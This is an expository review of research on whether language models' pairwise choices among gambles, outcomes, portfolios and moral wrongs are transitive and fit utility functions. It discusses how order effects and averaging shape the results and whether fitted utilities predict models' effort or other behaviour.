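In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models Tversky's three sets of gambles and two similar sets from later work. Five of the models were base models, which only continue a text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which the developer had trained further to answer users. Each question described two gambles, and the model had to complete the sentence "I choose Gamble" with a single token, the unit in which language models produce text.

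Song and colleagues worded the questions in six ways, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign, the word "dollars" or neither. For each wording, every language model answered every pair 20 times, ten times with each gamble first, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each combination of language model, gambles and wording, the researchers compared weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and the mixture model with a baseline that allows any choice probabilities.

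Of the resulting 600 Bayes factors, 11 favoured the baseline by more than about three to one, ten over the mixture model and one over WST. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the wording that combined percentages with dollar signs.

These models had far fewer cycles than Tversky's eight students, but he had screened the students and shown them the probabilities on discs. The models read the probabilities as numbers, which reduces cycles in people. Song and colleagues also list the last two gambles in Tversky's second set with chances of 10/24 and 11/24, where Tversky used 14/24 and 16/24. If the models were given the lower figures, the third gamble had both a better chance of winning and a larger prize than either of these, which would make cycles less likely.

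A bigger difficulty is that a model can pass these tests without comparing the gambles. If it always names the first gamble, it will choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20. Probabilities of one half satisfy both WST and the mixture model. The Bayes factor for WST would be 1, which is no evidence either way, but for the mixture model it would be nearly 20, close to the maximum. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model consistently explained the base models' choices best. The base models may have had changing rankings, or no preferences among the gambles.

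### Utilities for hundreds of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make the best-known case that language models' choices fit a utility function in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order. The outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, favouring pairs that seemed close in utility or whose outcomes had seldom appeared.

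The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as model size increased, to below 1 percent for the largest models.

They then fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and

P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

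where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. P(x,y) is at least one half exactly when μ(x) is at least μ(y), so the fitted model always satisfies WST. But it can violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST), because some outcomes can be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Then P(x,y) is .92 and P(y,z) is .60, but P(x,z) is only .77, when SST requires at least .92.

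The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit, and did so more accurately for larger models. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, or put them after long passages of code. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

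Newer models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the same kind of fit to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives differing by nationality, religion or animal species. Across 28 fits, the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every fit.

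In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), 12 models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster scored a set of three portfolios only if two of the choices implied a ranking, such as x over y and y over z, and then checked whether the third choice agreed. Random choices would score .5 on average. Eleven of the models scored between .957 and 1.000. The paper's text gives .957 as the lowest score, but its results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at .857, so about one in seven of that model's scored sets formed a cycle.

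All these figures are compatible with a rule like the one Tversky studied. If the employer in his example ignores gaps in intelligence of up to a tenth of the range, and applicants' scores for intelligence and experience are evenly spread and unrelated, the employer's preferences would form a cycle in only about 0.4 percent of random sets of three applicants. Five hundred options make 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate just below 1 percent could still mean about 200,000 cycles.

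High predictive accuracy does not rule out cycles either. A single order predicts nine of the ten majority choices of Tversky's subject 6, but the tenth creates three cycles. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a model's choices form cycles across a broad range of outcomes, but testing whether the model ignores small differences requires spacing the options as Tversky did.

### Testing a single utility function

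Chawla and colleagues, who found several orderings in people's Moral Machine choices, also tested seven open-weight language models. In four separate tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, the larger of two cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair to each model in both orders, with four wordings and several repetitions.

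Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity (SST). They ranked the items by their average share of wins and, for each set of three ranked x, y, z, measured how far P(x,z) fell short of the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). They then compared the average shortfall with what chance would produce if each choice probability depended only on the gap between the two items' average shares. The observed shortfall was significantly larger for almost every model and task. It was also significantly larger when they analysed each wording and order separately, so mixing prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

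The violations varied greatly in size. Within a single wording and order, the typical shortfall beyond chance ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The Qwen shortfall is statistically significant but negligible in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise explains the choices. They include Mazeika and colleagues' model among such models, but its unequal variances allow violations of SST, so their test does not reject it. A violation of SST is not necessarily a cycle, as the túngara frogs showed. Chawla and colleagues do give one example of a cycle in majority choices, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

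Their own explanation is that a model has several preference orderings and uses different ones on different occasions. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's choices and allowed for some answers being random. In most cases this mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single set of scores. For moral dilemmas, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of 4.9 equally common orderings, while fitting Gemma 4 31B's took one.

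Some of these orderings reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. On city sizes, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings put Denver third, almost level with New York, while its most common ordering put Denver 41st.

Several orderings also cannot explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering on three of the four tasks, and OLMo 3 7B needed only one for half-lives, yet both violated SST on those tasks. OLMo's violations there were among the largest in the study. Unequal noise could produce this pattern, as could differences in how easy the pairs are to compare.

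### Moral choices

The most direct test of WST in recent commercial models is *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. The wrongs included a boy setting traps for stray cats and a student copying exam answers. Each violated one of seven principles, among them fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and care for others' physical well-being.

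Wasson and colleagues made six sets of seven wrongs, one set for each principle, and presented every pair in both orders. They analysed the two orders separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than collecting repeated answers.

The choices met WST in 36 of the 60 sets. The model favoured one ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, meeting WST in ten of its 12 sets and the 90 percent standard in six. The mixture model fitted only 13 of the 60 sets.

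Sixty percent is well above chance. Seven options make 21 pairs and more than two million possible patterns of choice, of which only 5,040 are transitive. If the models had chosen at random, we would expect none of the 60 sets to meet WST. The test is also strict, because a model that chooses one option with a probability of .501 counts as preferring it, and one such near-tie can make a set fail.

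Presentation order is a more serious problem. Showing the wrongs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care went from worst of the seven to second least bad.

Position alone can create a transitive ranking. Suppose an experimenter always shows fairness before loyalty and authority, and loyalty before authority. A model that always answers "1" then ranks fairness first, loyalty second and authority third. If the experimenter reverses every pair, the ranking reverses too. Satisfying weak stochastic transitivity (WST) in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the wrongs themselves.

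### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models now satisfied both WST and the mixture model. All four averaged rankings put violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, with the rest in nearly the same order. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Gemini's averaged choices fitted the mixture model, although none of its 12 sets did.

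If every set of choices satisfies the mixture model, their average does too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. The average can also satisfy the model when the separate sets do not, since averaging often moves probabilities towards one half, where the triangle inequality is easy to meet.

Averaging choice probabilities across sets of choices can create or remove violations of weak stochastic transitivity (WST). In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has probabilities of .9, .6 and .9 for choosing x over y, y over z and x over z, which ranks the options x, y, z. Another set has probabilities of .2, .9 and 0, which ranks them y, z, x. The averages are .55, .75 and .45, which form a cycle in which x is favoured over y, y over z, and z over x.

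The averaged moral ranking may describe a real tendency, but it should not be read as a ranking that the model follows in each choice. Each principle appeared in six different wrongs, and a reasonable judge could think a cruel act worse than a disloyal one in some cases but not in others. In every set, human raters had judged the violation of physical care more serious than the disloyal act, so the models may have been responding to how serious the acts were.

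### Why the tests disagree

The table compares the main tests.

| Options | How researchers read the answers | Treatment of order | Condition tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles and similar ones | 20 sampled answers per pair | Pooled | WST and the mixture model | 11 violations in 600 tests |
| 500 states of the world | Repeated sampled answers | Averaged | No cycles in random sets of three | Cycles below 1% in the largest models |
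| Portfolios | Token probabilities or sampled answers | Averaged | Third choice agrees with the first two | Scores of .857 to 1.000 |
| Jokes, dilemmas, cities, isotopes | Repeated sampled answers | Pooled, then separate | SST | Violations for nearly every model and task |
| Moral wrongs | First-token probabilities | Separate | WST and the mixture model | 36 and 13 of 60 sets passed |

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders by arguing that a model may always answer "A" when it is indifferent. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the sum was $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it took the car in both. Averaging the orders also made the utilities fit better across many models. In Buchanan and Foster's study, several models almost always chose the portfolio in the same position when the two were identical.

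Averaging over the orders is a reasonable way to find out which outcome a model favours overall. But a user sees the options in only one order, so they may get an answer that the averaged preference does not predict. For moral choices, reversing the order often changed the ranking, so the average leaves out much of what determines the model's answer.

Sampled answers and first-token probabilities should roughly agree when the reply is a single token and the model does not reason first. But 20 samples cannot distinguish a probability of 0.501 from 0.5, and Song and colleagues' Bayes factors allow for that uncertainty. Wasson and colleagues treated the first-token probabilities as exact, so their test can detect smaller violations than Song and colleagues' can.

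This strictness also helps to explain why so few of the moral sets fitted a mixture. Small errors around a single ranking can violate the triangle inequality. For example, probabilities of .99, .99 and .95 for choosing x over y, y over z and x over z violate it, because .99 + .99 − .95 = 1.03, which is more than 1. Only five of GPT-5.2's sets passed the mixture test, so at least one of the six that met the 90 percent standard must have failed it.

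The results of Chawla and colleagues and of Wasson and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Chawla and colleagues' mixture is a special case of the general mixture model. Adding random noise to one set of Bradley-Terry scores gives a different transitive ranking each time, and a coin toss is the same as drawing any ranking with equal probability. Their model therefore always satisfies the triangle inequality and cannot exactly reproduce the 47 moral sets that failed the mixture test.

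However, the two teams tested different models and questions, and Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over eight combinations of wording and order. Pooling makes a mixture more likely to fit, so some of the orderings they found may reflect particular prompts. They also mainly showed that several orderings predict better than one, which can be true even if neither a single ordering nor a mixture fits exactly.

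A statement that language models violate random utility could mean several things, because papers use the term for different models. Chawla and colleagues use it for a single-utility model with the same noise for every option, which they reject. The "general random utility model" of Wasson and colleagues is the mixture model, which includes the explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer. Mazeika and colleagues use the same term for their model with unequal variances.

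### Models that reason before answering

Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off because they needed the probabilities of the first token, and Buchanan and Foster chose models that do not reason before answering. Both teams measured a model's immediate response, which may differ from the answer it would give after working through a question. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive.

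Chawla and colleagues included reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B Think, and recorded the answers they gave after reasoning. Both violated SST on all four tasks, so reasoning does not guarantee consistent choices. But these are small models, and the study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. Tak and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models often violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, but models that use additional reasoning tokens comply substantially better. None of these tests covers the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, which may not show the same violations as smaller or older models.

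### What a fitted utility shows about a model's aims

A utility function that predicts choices researchers left out of the fit is a useful summary of how a model answers a certain kind of question, but it does not show that the model wants the outcomes with high utility. Gemma 4 31B's answers about city sizes fit a single ordering, but the resulting scores are in effect estimates of population and give no reason to conclude that the model wants cities to be large. Asking "Which would you prefer?" comes closer to asking about the model's aims, but a model could answer consistently by reporting what a helpful assistant ought to prefer.

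Mazeika and colleagues offer further evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the choices. A simple linear formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the internal activity of larger models as they read the outcome, almost as well as the choices allowed. So these models encode information about how they will rank an outcome, but the result does not show whether that information influences anything besides the choice.

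Fitted utilities also depend on the role a model plays. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at .13. Without such a prompt, a model's utilities may be more stable, but they too could describe a character, the assistant that its developers trained it to be.

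"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. This ratio comes from a curve fitted to the utilities of different numbers of lives, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number. On such a curve, a modest difference in utility between two countries can correspond to a very large ratio of lives. GPT-4o may well favour Japanese lives over American ones when it has to choose, but the size of the ratio is much less certain.

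Zhou and Ackerman tested whether outcomes like these motivate a model. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The prompts came in pairs, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of AI judges then compared the two pieces of work without knowing what the model had been promised.

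| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and promising the models a preferred outcome worked no better than promising nothing. The models were able to do better work, since a direct plea for effort improved it in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Their work was worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the promised outcome, though this effect may come from training against harmful requests.

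The models may have had no reason to believe in the sponsor. Even the low-ranked outcomes, such as saving lives, may also have been good enough to motivate them, though that would not explain why offering no outcome made no difference. The experiment tested only whether a promised outcome makes a model write better, so a model might still act on its preferences when it can bring about an outcome directly.

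Some evidence suggests that the utilities fitted to language models' choices predict their other choices and recommendations better than they predict effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

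Developers can also change these preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios with a specified level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement on new questions from 73 to 91 percent. Neither result shows that the model would pursue the new preferences in other tasks.

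A model whose choices form cycles may still have aims. Tversky's subject 1 chose in cycles among gambles, but presumably wanted to win money throughout. A language model could likewise pursue a goal consistently and still have no stable ranking of two ways to achieve it.
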